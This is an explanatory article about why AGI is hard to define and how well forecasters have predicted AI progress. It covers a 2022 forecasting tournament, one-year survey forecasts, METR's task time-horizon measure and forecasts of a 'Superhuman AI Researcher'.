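The post *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It’s Near* argues that disputes about whether AGI has arrived suggest that it is close, just as people planning a trip to New York start to argue about which part of it they mean only as the trip approaches. A reply objects that this holds only for definitions of AGI close to the average one. If you define AGI as AI that builds Dyson spheres, vast structures for collecting a star's energy, other people's arguments about chatbots give you no reason to expect it soon.

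### How well people have forecast AI progress

Even with a perfect definition of AGI, any predicted date for its arrival would depend on how well people can forecast AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted events related to threats to humanity, including AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI achieved.

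| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but both overestimated progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or a rule that extended the current trend. The no-change rule would have missed the AI results, but it did well elsewhere because many of the other quantities changed slowly.

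The researchers in the 2023 survey made a similar mistake. They gave even odds that AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, which includes Navier–Stokes, within 27 years, or by around 2050. OpenAI announced its proof for Navier–Stokes three years after the survey. The researchers also expected AI to solve such a problem three years later than they expected machines to beat people at every task, although solving a mathematical problem is a task.

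Forecasts one year ahead have been better. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five AI tests and fairly close on two others. The forecasters badly underestimated progress on the fifth, a cybersecurity test. They also expected the combined yearly revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

This record is a reason to take early dates for AGI more seriously than forecasters did a few years ago, but it doesn't show how much earlier the later dates should be. Accuracy on short-term forecasts also doesn't show whose long-term views to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risks.

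The tournament's organisers also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, to avoid having to define the term themselves. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The question will have a definite answer, but the forecasts depend partly on what forecasters expected Bostrom to count as AGI.

### Measures without a finish line

Researchers can also track AI progress without deciding where AGI begins. In 2025 METR, an independent evaluator, published a measure based on how long tasks take people. If a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, its "time horizon" is one hour. METR found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

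This measure has no pass mark, but it still depends on whose time is measured. METR found that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as the software's maintainers did. A task that takes a contractor a day might take a maintainer an hour or so. If the horizon doubles every seven months, switching from contractors to maintainers would delay the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by 16 to 29 months. The choice would have little effect on the rate of growth if the ratio between their times stayed the same, so the trend is more reliable than any date predicted from it.

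Other forecasts name a particular capability. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will exist, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In November 2026 they all thought it likely to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. This target is much clearer than "AGI" because it is defined by a specific kind of work and a specific group of people, although no company is likely to test it by working without human researchers.

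Measuring how fast models are improving doesn't require human baselines. METR combined many test results into one score to compare Anthropic's models with one another. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Employers can't use such a score to tell whether a model can do a particular job. For that, someone would still have to compare the model with the people who do the job now.
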